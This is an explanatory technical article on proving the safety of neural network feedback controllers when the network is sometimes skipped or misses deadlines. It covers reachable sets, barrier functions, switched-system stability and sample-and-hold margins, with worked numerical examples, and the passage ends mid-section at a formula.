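# Safety proofs for control loops whose neural network runs only some of the time

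## What is a neural network control loop, and what does it mean to skip the network?

A neural network control loop is a feedback loop in which a trained neural network sets the input to a physical system, which engineers call the plant. The plant might be a car, pendulum, quadrotor or spacecraft. A sensor measures the plant's state, meaning the numbers (such as positions, speeds and angles) that determine how it will move next. The network turns the measurement into a command, an actuator such as a motor or brake applies it, the plant moves, and the cycle starts again.

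Most such loops run on a clock, and the usual safety proofs assume that the network runs at every tick. That assumption can fail in real systems, because a designer may leave the network out at some ticks to save energy or computing time, or an overloaded processor may deliver the output too late to use. Skipping the network means letting a tick pass without a new output from it, while the plant keeps moving and the actuator keeps applying some input.

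### One cycle of the loop

The control period is the fixed time between two moments at which the controller may run. In a typical case from a yearly friendly competition among verification tools, an adaptive cruise control has a period of 0.1 seconds (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026, *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report*). Ten times a second, a network of five layers with 20 neurons each takes in the set speed, the desired time gap, the car's own speed, the distance to the car ahead and the relative speed, and outputs one acceleration command. The car keeps moving between commands, so the actuator needs a value to apply in the meantime. The standard choice is the zero-order hold, which keeps the last command constant until the next one arrives.

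In symbols, the plant follows a differential equation ẋ = f(x, u, w), where x is the state, u the input and w a disturbance such as a gust of wind. The networks in this field are mostly feedforward: numbers pass through the layers in one direction, and each layer multiplies them by a matrix of weights, adds a constant vector and applies a simple nonlinear function to every entry. (A popular one, the ReLU, replaces negative numbers by zero.) A feedforward network N has no memory, so the same state always produces the same command. Harapanahalli, Jafarpour and Coogan (2023), in *Contraction-Guided Adaptive Partitioning for Reachability Analysis of Neural Network Controlled Systems*, write the whole loop as

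ẋ(t) = f(x(t), N(x(tₖ)), w(t)) for tₖ ≤ t ≤ tₖ₊₁.

In this formula, the plant moves according to its present state x(t), but the command is computed from x(tₖ), the state at the last update, and becomes more out of date until the next one. The update times t₀, t₁, t₂ and so on must increase but need not be evenly spaced. Updating at every control period is an extra assumption, which skipping the network drops.

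Many loops also convert values before or after the network, and a proof has to include these conversions. In the spacecraft-docking example in *POLAR-Express* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2023), the loop divides positions by 1,000 before they enter the network, and a tanh function maps the raw output into a fixed range before it reaches the thrusters.

### What "safe" means, and how to state it

A loop is safe if its state never enters a specified unsafe set. For the cruise control, the unsafe set contains every state in which the gap to the car ahead is smaller than 10 metres plus the distance the controlled car travels in 1.4 seconds at its current speed. The car ahead brakes suddenly, and the loop has to stay out of the unsafe set for five seconds from every starting state in a given range. In that range, the car ahead starts between 90 and 110 metres along the road, and both cars' speeds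 also vary. A proof has to cover the whole range, which simulations can only sample, so it works with sets of states.

The reachable set holds every state the system can be in at time t, over all permitted starts X₀ and disturbances W:

R(t) = { x(t) : x(0) ∈ X₀ and w(s) ∈ W for all s ≤ t }.

Computing it exactly is rarely feasible. Tools compute an over-approximation instead, a set that certainly contains the reachable set and may be larger:

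R̂(t) ⊇ R(t).

If R̂(t) and the unsafe set share no state at any time up to some horizon, then no permitted run becomes unsafe before that horizon. If they do overlap, the loop may still be safe, because the overlap may consist entirely of states that the real system never visits. *Chebyshev Polynomial Zonotope Abstractions for Certified Reachability of Learning-Enabled Systems* (Xie and Alanwar, 2026) therefore uses two verdicts, PROVEN and UNKNOWN. A loop that gets UNKNOWN may be unsafe, or it may be safe but have a loose enclosure.

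A reachable set covers a limited stretch of time. For a guarantee without an end date one needs an invariant set, a set S that the system never leaves while the controller runs at every step. If g(x) is the state one control period after x, the condition at the update moments is

x ∈ S ⇒ g(x) ∈ S.

Two kinds of function help to find and check such sets. Li, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN*, give both in forms that a current network verifier can handle. A barrier function h is non-negative exactly on the safe set and satisfies, for some α > 0 and a controller π,

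∇h(x) · f(x, π(x)) ≥ −α h(x).

The left side is the rate at which h changes along the motion. At the edge of the safe set, h is zero, so the condition does not allow it to decrease and the state cannot leave the set. Further inside, h may decrease, but no faster than a rate proportional to its current value.

A Lyapunov function V is an energy-like function that is zero at the target, positive everywhere else, and satisfies, for some κ between 0 and 1,

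V(g(x)) ≤ (1 − κ) V(x).

The "energy" V loses at least a fraction κ of its value at each step, so the state converges to the target. The region where V is below a fixed level is also invariant, as long as the decrease holds throughout that region.

Both conditions assume that the network runs. The map g includes one new evaluation of it per period. The barrier condition makes the stronger assumption that the command π(x) is always computed from the current state. A zero-order hold violates this assumption between updates, even if the network is never skipped.

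### How to verify a loop whose network runs every time

The standard procedure propagates a set of states through the loop, one control period at a time. Wang and colleagues describe it roughly as follows.

1. Take the set Xᵢ of possible states at the start of the period. At the first step this is X₀.
2. Bound the network's output over that set: find Uᵢ ⊇ N(Xᵢ).
3. Push Xᵢ through the plant's differential equation for one control period, with the input constant at any value in Uᵢ. The result is a flowpipe, a chain of sets that covers every moment of the period and not just its end.
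4. Add the flowpipe to the over-approximation, take its final set as Xᵢ₊₁, and return to step 2.

After the last period, the tool compares the collected flowpipes with the unsafe set. Xie and Alanwar show by induction that this kind of argument is sound. The first set contains all permitted starting states. If the set at step i contains every state reachable at that step, then propagating it forward one step gives a set that contains every state reachable at step i+1. They also point out that a proof about the update moments does not cover the times in between, which need a separate enclosure.

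A neural network makes step 2 hard. The α,β-CROWN verifier, which Li and colleagues explain in detail, bounds each nonlinear function between two straight lines. For a ReLU whose input ranges from a negative to a positive value, the upper line joins the two end points of the curve, and the lower line runs through the origin with a slope between 0 and 1. The verifier then works backwards through the layers, combining these lines to get linear lower and upper bounds on the output in terms of the input. One pass takes about as much computation as a gradient. If the bounds are too loose, the verifier splits the input set and repeats the process on the pieces, handling tens of thousands at once on a graphics processor.

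Even with good bounds on the network, the computed set of states can grow without limit when the loop is stable. Suppose the plant is ẋ = u, the period is half a second, and the network computes exactly u = −x. From any start in [−1, 1], the true state halves at every update. Now suppose the calculation keeps only the ranges of x and u, which are both [−1, 1]. These ranges are tight, but they lose the relation u = −x. The calculation therefore has to allow for x = 1 together with u = 1, and the set after one period is [−1.5, 1.5]. After four periods it extends beyond ±5, while the true states lie within ±0.0625.

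The remedy is to keep track of how the command depends on the state. If the tool stores the command as u = −x + e, where the error e is between −0.1 and 0.1, the next state is 0.5x + 0.5e and the set shrinks to [−0.55, 0.55]. POLAR-Express does this with Taylor models, which each consist of a polynomial and an interval that bounds the error. The polynomial's variables are the initial state and time. The tool carries it through the network layer by layer, then through the plant and into the next period, so the state many steps later is still an approximate function of the initial state.

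Wang and colleagues (2023) compared POLAR-Express with six other tools. POLAR-Express proved a six-variable cruise-control benchmark in under three seconds. A combination of α,β-CROWN for the network and a separate tool for the plant, with ranges passed between them, was still inconclusive after half an hour. On a quadrotor with twelve state variables, that combination broke down after three control steps, and only POLAR-Express completed a proof, in about nine minutes. *Reachability Analysis of Neural Network Control Systems* (Zhang, Ruan and Xu, 2023) also describes how the computed ranges grow in tools that join a network bound to a plant analysis in this way.

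This comparison calls for some caution because it comes from the tool's own developers and is now dated. It also does not show that Taylor models are the only solution. CORA, a tool that Wang and colleagues put in the range-based group, proved the same cruise control safe in 3.7 seconds. It represents sets as polynomial zonotopes, which keep track of how the state variables depend on each other. Splitting the starting set into small pieces also helps, because a small set leaves less room for false combinations. Tracking dependencies matters more when the loop skips the network, because a held command depends on the state from several periods ago. A tool that does not track that dependency will have the same problem as in the ẋ = u example.

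### No method settles every case

In *The Reachability Problem for Neural-Network Control Systems*, Schilling and Zimmermann (2024) proved that whether a loop can ever reach a specified set of states is undecidable in general, meaning that no algorithm can always finish and give the correct answer. Researchers already knew this for sufficiently complicated plants, but the new result holds even for a plant that only copies the command into the state.

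The proof uses the control loop to simulate a two-counter machine, a minimal computer whose instructions can add one to a counter, subtract one, jump if a counter is zero, or stop. By a classical result, no algorithm can determine, for every such machine, whether it will stop. Schilling and Zimmermann construct a ReLU network whose three inputs are the current line number and the two counters, and whose three outputs are their next values. Each turn of the control loop then executes one instruction, and the state reaches the "stop" line exactly when the machine stops. Six hidden layers, whole-number weights and a single starting state are enough.

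For plants that certain automata can describe, including some that switch between linear rules, the problem is semi-decidable, meaning that a procedure will find a route to the target set if one exists but may run forever if none does. When the target set is the set of unsafe states, the procedure can prove that an unsafe loop is unsafe but may never prove that a safe one is safe. Allowing skips cannot make the general problem easier, because it still includes loops that never skip.

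The theorem concerns an unlimited number of steps, and its construction relies on counters that can grow without bound. The theorem does not rule out a proof for a particular loop, or for five seconds of driving. In practice, verification tools either stop at a finite horizon or search for an invariant set, and they return UNKNOWN for some safe loops.

### Where the tools stand

*ARCH-COMP25 Category Report* (Manzanas Lopez, Althoff and colleagues, 2025) lists five participants in the 2025 competition: CORA, CROWN-Reach, immrax, JuliaReach and NNV. All but NNV returned in 2026 and faced the same 12 benchmarks. According to Sasaki and colleagues, what they could prove hardly changed. JuliaReach became faster, cutting the time for one double-pendulum proof from 40 minutes to 14.

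Benchmark loops still use small networks, with at most a thousand neurons and five hidden layers, although verifiers can handle larger networks in isolation. CORA now proves a twelve-variable quadrotor benchmark in 33 seconds, while CROWN-Reach splits the starting set into 1,024 pieces and takes almost an hour. Spacecraft docking remains unsolved for its full set of starting states. Sasaki and colleagues attribute this to its safety rule, a speed limit that rises with the distance to the target. The rule is nonlinear because speed and distance are both square roots of sums of squared state variables. Newer methods may ease some of these limits. Xie and Alanwar replaced Taylor polynomials, which are accurate around a point, with Chebyshev polynomials fitted to the whole set, and some of their test loops went from UNKNOWN to PROVEN.

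One of the easiest benchmarks best shows how skipping the network can affect safety. A network has to swing a pendulum towards upright and keep its angle between 0 and 1 radian from 0.5 to 1 second after the start. CORA, CROWN-Reach and JuliaReach all prove that it does so when the network runs every 0.05 seconds and the actuator holds the command in between. The fourth tool, immrax, only supports networks that act continuously. The same network fails when it acts continuously, and Sasaki and colleagues show a run that has not entered the safe range by 0.5 seconds. A safety result therefore applies to a network with specific update times, and even running the network more often can invalidate it.

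None of the 12 benchmarks contains a skipped step. The tools cover neural network controllers that run on schedule. The model of Harapanahalli and colleagues comes closest to skipping because it allows irregular update times, but it requires those times to be fixed beforehand rather than chosen by a network.

### Why a network does not run

The system may skip the network deliberately, when a supervising rule checks the state and establishes that the plant can do without a new command for now. The designer controls when these skips can happen, so the proof only has to cover the skips that the rule permits.

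A missed deadline occurs when the network was supposed to run but its output was not ready when the actuator needed it. Unlike a deliberate skip, nobody chooses when this happens, and the loop may not detect it until the deadline passes. The proof therefore has to hold for every pattern of misses the hardware might produce, which is hopeless for an unstable plant unless something limits them. A common limit is the (m,K) constraint, which allows at most m misses in any K consecutive steps.

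In an event-triggered loop, the network is off by default and runs only when the state meets a condition called the event trigger. Long gaps between runs are therefore normal, and their lengths depend on how the plant moves. The safety proof has to show that the trigger always fires in time.

### What the actuator applies instead

Whatever the cause, the plant receives some input during a skipped step. There are four usual candidates for this skip input.

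| Skip input | What the actuator applies | Responds to the present state? |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | u = 0 | No |
| Last value held | u = N(x(tₖ)), where tₖ is the last update | No |
| Fallback controller | u = b(x), where b is a simpler control law | Yes |
| Stored sequence | The next entry in a list of commands from an earlier run | No |

Zero input is the simplest choice and can be harmless if the plant settles by itself, but the pendulum above does not. It starts between 1 and 1.175 radians from upright, either at rest or moving outward. With zero torque, gravity accelerates it outward at about 1.7 radians per second squared or more. If the network never ran, the pendulum would fail the requirement from every permitted start.

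Holding the last command extends the zero-order hold over a longer gap. If the update times are known in advance, the standard procedure stays almost the same, except that step 3 covers the whole gap instead of one period. A held command can do more harm than a zero command, for instance when hard braking continues after it is no longer needed.

When the network is skipped, a fallback controller still responds to feedback, usually through a formula that takes little compute, and the proof must then cover a loop that switches between two controllers. A stored sequence of commands requires a network or planner that produces several per run. Those commands account for how the plant should move, but they cannot correct for a disturbance that arrives after the run, and the sequence eventually ends.

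Which input is suitable when the network is skipped depends on why it was skipped. Zero, a held value and a stored command are available immediately, even when the processor is overloaded. A fallback controller needs a fresh measurement and computing time. Unless the designer reserves that time, the overload that delayed the network can also delay the fallback.

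## Why can a proof fail once some steps are skipped?

A safety proof covers one plant under one rule for choosing its input. Skipping the network changes the rule, so the proof no longer applies, even if the loop happens to stay safe. Published guarantees specify the controller they cover. *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers* (2026) presents a method that repairs an unsafe controller until a verifier can certify it. Its soundness theorem covers every run of the loop under the repaired controller, for a stated number of control steps or for all time. If the network is skipped at the fifth step and the actuator applies zero instead, that input does not come from the repaired controller, so the theorem does not cover the run.

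The calculations behind such theorems also assume that each command lasts exactly one control period. This is the standard procedure, and the method in *Parallel Differentiable Reachability for Learning and Planning with Certified Neural Dynamics* (2026) follows it. If the real actuator keeps the old value for two periods, the sets for the second period are computed from a command it never received.

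An invariance proof constrains the next state when the network runs, but not after a skip. A loop with skips is a switched system, which means that at each step it follows one of several rules, called modes, and a switching sequence determines which one. The original proof covers only the sequence in which the network runs at every step.

### A small example, with numbers

Take a plant with one state variable:

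x(t+1) = 1.2 x(t) + u(t) + w(t), with |w(t)| ≤ 0.1.

Without control, the state x grows by 20 per cent per step, and the disturbance w can push it a little in either direction. The safe set is |x| ≤ 1. The controller is a ReLU network with two hidden neurons, which compute max(0, x) and max(0, −x). The output layer multiplies these by −0.7 and 0.7 respectively and adds the results, so the network computes u = −0.7x.

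When the network runs at every step, the loop becomes x(t+1) = 0.5x(t) + w(t). From any state in [−1, 1], the next state has magnitude at most 0.5 + 0.1 = 0.6. The interval [−1, 1] is therefore invariant with a margin of 0.4, which completes the proof.

Now suppose the loop starts at x = 1, runs the network once and then skips it twice. The first step again leaves the state between 0.4 and 0.6. If the actuator applies zero at the skipped steps, the worst case is 1.2 × 0.6 + 0.1 = 0.82 after the first skip and 1.2 × 0.82 + 0.1 = 1.084 after the second, which is outside the safe set.

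If the actuator holds the last command instead, it keeps applying −0.7, which the network computed for x = 1. After one skip the state lies between −0.32 and 0.12, much closer to the centre than with zero input. But the outdated command keeps pushing the state down even though it is already near or below zero, and after the second skip the state lies between −1.184 and −0.456. Starting from x = −1 gives the same numbers with the signs reversed.

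| Largest possible \|x\| | Network runs every time | Skips with zero input | Skips with last command held |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| After step 1 (the network runs) | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| After step 2 (first skip) | 0.4 | 0.82 | 0.32 |
| After step 3 (second skip) | 0.3 | 1.084 | 1.184 |

Two skips in a row are enough to break the guarantee with either input. This could easily go unnoticed in a simulation that leaves out the disturbance, because the final states would then be 0.72 and −0.82, both safe.

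The example also shows that a stable loop can be unsafe, which matters because much of the literature on missed control steps proves only stability. Suppose the loop repeats "run, skip, skip" forever, with zero input on the skipped steps. Each cycle multiplies the state by 0.5 × 1.2 × 1.2 = 0.72, so without disturbances the state converges to zero and a stability proof would succeed. But disturbances can still push the state out of the safe set during the first cycle.

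### Is it better to hold the last command or to apply zero?

In the example, holding is better for one skip and worse for two. Schenato (2009), in *To zero or to hold control inputs with lossy links?*, found a similar result for linear controllers whose commands are lost at random. He computed the best controller for each skip input and compared their average costs. Neither input was always better, even for plants with a single state variable, and the ranking depended on the loss probability and on how heavily the cost counted control effort. Holding makes sense while the plant is moving towards its target, since the right command is probably similar to the previous one. Once the plant has settled, the right command is close to zero, so applying zero makes sense.

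*Optimal Control for Discrete-time NCSs with Input Delay and Markovian Packet Losses* (2020) describes holding as the better choice in most cases, especially during transitions. Holding may be a reasonable default for average performance, but a safety proof also has to cover the remaining cases, such as the example's second skip.

The ranking can also depend on what the processor does with a late computation. *Stability of Linear Systems under Extended Weakly-Hard Constraints* (Vreman, Pazzaglia and colleagues, 2021) analysed a linear controller for an industrial process under two policies. Under "Kill", the processor abandons a computation that misses its deadline. Under "Skip-Next", it lets the computation finish during the next period instead of starting a new one, then uses the result.

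The joint spectral radius is the fastest long-run growth per step that any permitted sequence of modes can produce. A value below 1 proves that the state converges to zero. With at most one miss in any two steps, Skip-Next gave a value of at most 0.924 with zero input and about 0.958 with a held command, so zero was better. Under Kill the order seemed to reverse, with upper bounds of 1.070 for zero and 1.029 for holding, but those bounds are too loose to settle the ranking, and neither proves stability. A description of a skipped step therefore has to include how the late computation is handled and which command is applied, as well as the missed deadline.

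### Why is it not enough to check each mode separately?

One might hope to prove that the loop behaves well when the network runs, prove that it behaves well when the network is silent, and combine the two results. This fails even for very simple systems. Consider a state with two entries, a and b, and two modes:

- Mode A: the next a is 0.5a + 2b, and the next b is 0.5b.
- Mode B: the next a is 0.5a, and the next b is 2a + 0.5b.

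Mode A multiplies the state by the matrix with rows (0.5, 2) and (0, 0.5), and mode B multiplies it by the transpose of that matrix. Both matrices have 0.5 as their only eigenvalue, so repeating either mode alone makes every state converge to zero.

If the state starts at (a, b) = (0, 1), mode A alone takes it to (2, 0.5), then (2, 0.25), then (1.5, 0.125), and it continues to shrink. The state grows at first because mode A feeds b into a, but b halves at every step, so the growth soon stops. If the modes alternate, mode B takes over when a is large and feeds it back into b. The state then goes from (2, 0.5) to (1, 4.25), (9, 2.125) and (4.5, 19.06). The matrix for one full A–B cycle has an eigenvalue of about 4.49, so the state eventually grows by that factor every two steps.

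Each mode has its own Lyapunov function, but mode B can raise mode A's. *Stability and Stabilizability of Switched Linear Systems* (Lin and Antsaklis, 2005) surveys the remedies. If one common Lyapunov function decreases under every mode, the system converges under any switching sequence. The
 survey also states that a system with linear modes converges under arbitrary switching if and only if, for some n, every product of n mode matrices has norm below 1. The A–B pair fails this condition for every n because alternating products never become small.

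Stable modes do guarantee a stable switched system when the mode matrices commute, meaning that the order of multiplication does not matter, or when they are all symmetric. Plain numbers commute, so a one-variable plant with zero skip input cannot show the A–B effect. However, its skip mode is itself unstable, with a growth factor of 1.2, so the loop cannot skip the network indefinitely. It can tolerate some skipping if it runs the network often enough.

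Testing regular schedules, such as skipping every second or every third step, does not prove that a system is stable under every schedule. Morris (2025), in *Stability with respect to periodic switching laws does not imply global stability*, constructed a linear system with four state variables and four modes that converges to zero under every repeating schedule but fails to converge under one that never repeats. He combined two smaller systems, each of which avoids decay only when the switching follows one specific rhythm. The two rhythms have an irrational ratio, so a non-repeating schedule can match both but a repeating one cannot. The result shows that testing only regular schedules can miss a failure, but it does not describe a typical control loop, because the system runs in continuous time and its state stays bounded.

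These stability results are for linear modes. They apply to the running example because its network computes a linear function. An ordinary ReLU network follows different linear rules in different regions of the state space, so a proof for it must account for changes between these rules as well as skipped steps.

### Why does an average skipping rate prove nothing?

In the running example, a promise that the network misses only 1 per cent of its steps does not guarantee safety. Even if the network has run for a very long time, a constant disturbance of 0.1 can keep the state at 0.2 or slightly above, where the disturbance balances the network's pull towards zero. Five skips in a row with zero input then take the state to 0.34, 0.51, 0.71, 0.95 and 1.24. A schedule of 495 runs followed by five skips is therefore unsafe, even though it skips only 1 per cent of steps. Strict alternation, beginning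 with a run, skips 50 per cent of steps and is safe forever, because the state is at most 0.6 after each run and at most 0.82 after each skip.

Random losses lead to the same problem. Schenato's theory gives a critical loss probability of 1/1.2², or about 0.69, for this plant with zero skip input. Below it, some linear controller makes the average squared state converge to zero in the absence of disturbances. For the network's fixed gain of −0.7, the corresponding limit is 0.63. A loss rate of one half is below both limits. But if the loop starts at x = 1, the first command has a 50 per cent chance of being lost, which would move the state to 1.2 even without a disturbance. The average over all possible runs can therefore converge even when many individual runs are unsafe.

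It helps to limit how many steps can be skipped in any stretch of time. *Weakly hard real-time systems* (Bernat, Burns and Liamosi, 2001) introduced this idea for computing tasks in general, arguing that most systems with strict deadlines can tolerate some misses if these follow a known and predictable pattern. The (m,K) constraint is one such limit. *Robust performance for switched systems with constrained switching* (Lang, Seidel and Allgöwer, 2024) points out that limits on every window support deterministic guarantees, which safety-critical applications need. *REPOSE* (2026) still uses this approach, fitting security checks into the slack that a bounded number of missed deadlines creates.

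### What does a new proof have to fix?

A proof for a loop with skips has to specify four things that the old proof could leave out.

1. The skip input. This includes the treatment of late computations, as the Kill and Skip-Next results show. If the actuator holds the last command, the proof also has to track that command, because x alone no longer determines what happens next. In the running example, a skipped step takes the pair (x, v), where v is the held command, to (1.2x + v + w, v). The old invariant set is a set of values of x, and the new proof needs a set of pairs.

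2. The permitted patterns of skipping. The proof has to cover every sequence that the hardware or the supervising rule can produce, including the irregular ones. For the example, "never two skips in a row" and "at most 1 per cent on average" lead to opposite answers.

3. The states at which skipping is allowed. A limit on the pattern is not always sufficient by itself. With zero input, a single skip at x = 1 can take the state to 1.3, however rare skips are. Conversely, if |x| is at most 0.5 when the network last runs, two skips are harmless: the state stays below 0.73 with zero input and below 0.78 with a held command.

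The safe set may also be larger than the invariant set. In *Opportunistic Intermittent Control with Safety Guarantees for Autonomous Systems*, which studies linear plants that receive zero input during skips, Huang, Xu and colleagues (2020) point out that a skip can then take the state out of the invariant set but leave it in the safe set. From there, even running the controller again may not keep the state safe.

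For neural networks, *Energy-Efficient Control Adaptation with Safety Guarantees for Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems* (Wang, Huang and Zhu, 2020) computes a separate invariant set for each available controller and lets the system select a controller only if that controller's set contains the current state. A fallback controller can safely take over under the same condition. In *Learning When to Act* (2026), a learned policy chooses the command and the time until the next update, and a safety layer checks that time before the loop uses it.

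4. The behaviour between updates. The running example defines the state only at whole steps. In a physical plant, a longer gap gives the state more time to leave the safe set and return unnoticed.

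## What must be proved about the states between two updates?

Take a cart on a straight track whose input is its acceleration, x″ = u. The cart is safe while its position x is at most 1. At one update it is at x = 0.9 and moves towards the limit at a speed of 0.6. The network commands full braking, u = −1, and the actuator holds that command for 1.2 seconds, until the next update. In between, the position is

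x(t) = 0.9 + 0.6t − 0.5t².

At t = 1.2 the position is 0.9 again, so both sampled positions are safe. But the cart crosses the limit after 0.2 seconds, peaks at 1.08 after 0.6 seconds and returns below the limit after 1 second. A proof that checks only the update times would accept this run, even though it is unsafe for two thirds of its length.

At a speed of 0.6, with braking of at most 1, the cart needs a distance of 0.6²/2 = 0.18 to stop, and it has only 0.1, so more frequent updates would not have prevented this failure. The mistake was to count the starting state as acceptable, and checking the state only every 1.2 seconds does not reveal that mistake.

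Skipping updates allows larger undetected deviations between samples. If the acceleration never exceeds 1 in size, the position between two updates T seconds apart can rise above the straight line joining the two sampled positions by at most T²/8. With updates every 0.4 seconds, that limit is 0.02. Skipping two updates in a row lengthens the gap to 1.2 seconds and makes the limit nine times as large, 0.18.

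The running example from the previous section does not show the problem because its plant has only one state variable. Under a constant input and disturbance, such a plant moves in one direction between updates, so its extreme values occur at the updates themselves. The cart has both a position and a speed, so it can leave the safe region after one update and return before the next, and a check made only at the updates would miss this.

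### Enclosing every moment of the gap

The most direct remedy is to compute a set that contains every state the plant visits between updates, and check whether it overlaps the unsafe states. The flowpipes in the standard verification loop are such sets for one control period. *Safety Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems* (Clavière, Asselin and colleagues, 2020) uses validated simulation to build them, which solves differential equations and returns boxes guaranteed to contain the true solutions.

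Suppose the plant starts somewhere in a box X and the command u stays fixed for a time T. The method looks for a larger box B that satisfies

X + [0, T] · f(B, u) ⊆ B.

The left side contains every point the plant could reach from X by moving for at most T seconds at a velocity that occurs somewhere in B. If all these points lie in B, no solution can leave B before time T. A numerical integration step with a guaranteed error bound then gives a tighter box for the states at time T, and the next period starts from that box.

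For the cart, this test bounds the speed between −0.6 and 0.6 and the position between 0.18 and 1.62. These bounds contain the true peak position of 1.08 but are very loose. Cutting the gap into twelve pieces of 0.1 seconds, and starting each piece from the exact state at that moment, lowers the upper bound on position to 1.085. Clavière and colleagues cut every control period into ten pieces for the same reason.

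Their test case was ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft in which a set of small neural networks replaces the original lookup tables. Once a second, one of the networks picks one of five turn rates. In the test, the two aircraft fly at 700 and 600 feet per second, and a collision means coming within 500 feet of each other. Head-on, they approach at 1,300 feet per second, so an intruder could cross the 1,000-foot-wide collision circle between two updates. Clavière and colleagues point out that an earlier analysis of the same system was unsound because it looked only at separate instants.

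They divided the starting states into 198,764 boxes and, in about 12 days, proved the system safe for 90.3 per cent of the states by volume. The remaining states are undecided, and in most of them the intruder approaches from the left or right.

This method covers a neural network controller that runs at every step. Extending it to skipped steps, during which the last command is held, would take little work because each stored set already pairs a box of plant states with the command in force. At a skipped step, the analysis would update the box and keep the command. Simulating the plant would take as long as before, but the analysis would have one fewer network evaluation to bound.

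### Demanding a margin at each update

Enclosures of this kind usually take too long to compute while the system runs. A barrier function offers a cheaper test: one inequality at the moment of the update. A held command may satisfy the usual condition, ḣ ≥ −αh, at the update and violate it shortly afterwards. The remedy is to ask for more at the start:

ḣ(xₖ, uₖ) ≥ −α h(xₖ) + ν(T).

Here xₖ and uₖ are the state and command at the update, T is the hold time and ν(T) is a margin that has to cover everything that can go wrong before the next update. Breeden, Garg and Panagou (2021), in *Control Barrier Functions in Sampled-Data Systems*, start from a margin in earlier work,

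ν₀(T) = (l₁D / l₂)(e^(l₂T) − 1),

and derive several smaller ones. Their plants have the form ẋ = f(x) + g(x)u, so ḣ consists of a part p(x) that comes from the plant's own motion and a part q(x)u that comes from the input. The constants are as follows.

- D is the highest speed at which the state can move, over all safe states and permitted inputs.
- l₂ is the most that ḣ can change per unit of distance while the input stays fixed. It equals the steepest slope of p plus the steepest slope of q times the largest permitted input.
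- l₁ is l₂ plus the steepest slope of αh. It limits how fast the whole expression ḣ + αh can change with distance.

To derive ν₀(T), let d be the distance the state has drifted since the update. If the drift starts at speed D and can accelerate as d grows, then at worst ḋ = D + l₂d, which gives d = (D/l₂)(e^(l₂T) − 1) after time T. The expression ḣ + αh can fall by at most l₁ times this distance, which is ν₀(T). If it was at least ν₀(T) at the update, it therefore stays non-negative until the hold ends, so the barrier condition is satisfied throughout.

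This margin is poorly suited to skipping updates because it grows exponentially with the gap between them. If q is the value of e^(l₂T) for one control period, a gap of k periods multiplies the margin by 1 + q + q² + … + q^(k−1). The exponential is unnecessary because D is already the highest speed anywhere in the safe set, so the state cannot drift further than DT. The smaller margin ν₁(T) = l₁DT is therefore enough, and it grows only in proportion to the gap.

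A further margin, ν₂, drops the slopes and measures directly how far ḣ + αh can fall among the states reachable during one hold. The last one, ν₃, gives up on keeping the barrier condition true at every moment and only keeps h itself from becoming negative. Let M be the fastest rate at which ḣ can fall. The condition at the update is

ḣ(xₖ, uₖ) ≥ −(γ/T) h(xₖ) + ½TM, with γ between 0 and 1,

and at any time τ into the hold it guarantees

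h ≥ (1 − γτ/T) h(xₖ) + ½τM(T − τ) ≥ 0.

Breeden and colleagues computed all four for a simple wheeled robot that steers around an obstacle and for a spacecraft that must not point an instrument at the sun, both with a hold time of 0.1 seconds.

| Margin | What it bounds | Wheeled robot | Spacecraft |
|---|---|---|---|
| ν₀ | Drift that may accelerate | 1.3 × 10⁵⁰ | 14.2 |
| ν₁ | Drift at top speed | 570 | 2.9 |
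| ν₂ | Fall of the barrier expression over reachable states | 0.69 | 0.88 |
| ν₃ | Curvature of h | 0.13 | 0.12 |

With ν₀ or ν₁, the robot turned away from its target because no route satisfied the condition. In a second test, with a corridor 0.3 units wide, the robot got through only with ν₃.

These margins are global because their constants describe the worst state in the whole safe set. A local margin uses only the states reachable from xₖ within one hold, so it is never larger and is often much smaller where the state changes slowly. Computing it requires an extra maximisation at every update, which uses some of the computing time that skipping network runs was meant to save.

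The running example shows how much these choices matter. With time measured in control periods, the plant follows ẋ = 0.182x + 0.912u, which gives exactly 1.2x + u after one period. The example leaves out the disturbance, holds the last command and uses h = 1 − x². Solving the equation shows that under a held command the state stays safe for 3.2 periods from any start in [−1, 1]. With α = 1, ν₀ certifies gaps of up to 0.22 periods and ν₁ up to 0.28. With γ = 1, ν₃ certifies gaps of up to 1.10 periods. Only ν₃ can therefore prove that the loop is safe when it never skips, since its gaps then last one period. None of the three global margins permits a single skip, although two skips in a row would be safe without the disturbance. At the edge of the safe set, the network raises h at a rate of 0.91, while ν₀ requires a rate of 10.5 for a gap of one period, 89 for two and 671 for three.

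A margin also makes part of the safe set unusable, because the state must stop approaching the edge before reaching it. For the spacecraft, lengthening the hold from 0.01 to 0.1 seconds has the same effect as skipping nine updates out of ten. It widens the unusable strip, measured in values of h, from 0.20 to 2.0 with ν₁ and from 0.00013 to 0.013 with ν₃. The ν₃ strip grows with the square of the hold time, while the ν₁ strip grows only in proportion to it, but the ν₃ strip is still far narrower at both hold times.

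Singletary, Chen and Ames (2020), in *Control Barrier Functions for Sampled-Data Systems with Input Delays*, had already checked the barrier condition over reachable states instead of adding a slope-based margin. Their set contains every state reachable during one hold under any permitted input, including states the chosen command would never reach. They include these states because the fast optimiser that selects the command could not handle the constraint if the set depended on that command. If the condition fails near the edge, a backup controller takes over. At a skipped step the command is already fixed, so this reason no longer applies, and a check could follow the held command alone.

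The controllers in these results solve a small optimisation problem at each update, instead of running a neural network, to find the permitted command closest to a desired one. A network can replace them if a verifier shows that its output satisfies the inequality at every safe state, or if the same optimiser corrects its output before it reaches the actuator. T must then be the longest gap the loop permits between updates. Updating earlier does not break the guarantee, which covers every moment up to T.

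### Allowing a small violation, or pushing back harder at the edge

Many engineers sample fast and assume that any violation between updates will be small. *Safety of Sampled-Data Systems with Control Barrier Functions* (Taylor, Dorobantu and colleagues, 2022) formalizes this idea as practical safety. A system is practically safe if sampling fast enough keeps its state as close to the safe set as desired, though perhaps not inside it.

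Bahati, Ong and Ames (2023), in *Sample-and-Hold Safety with Control Barrier Functions*, work out how fast is fast enough. They treat the out-of-date measurement as a disturbance. If the controller would be safe when acting continuously, and if the enlarged set is all states with h ≥ −d, then the state stays in the enlarged set as long as

T ≤ αd / (LλB).

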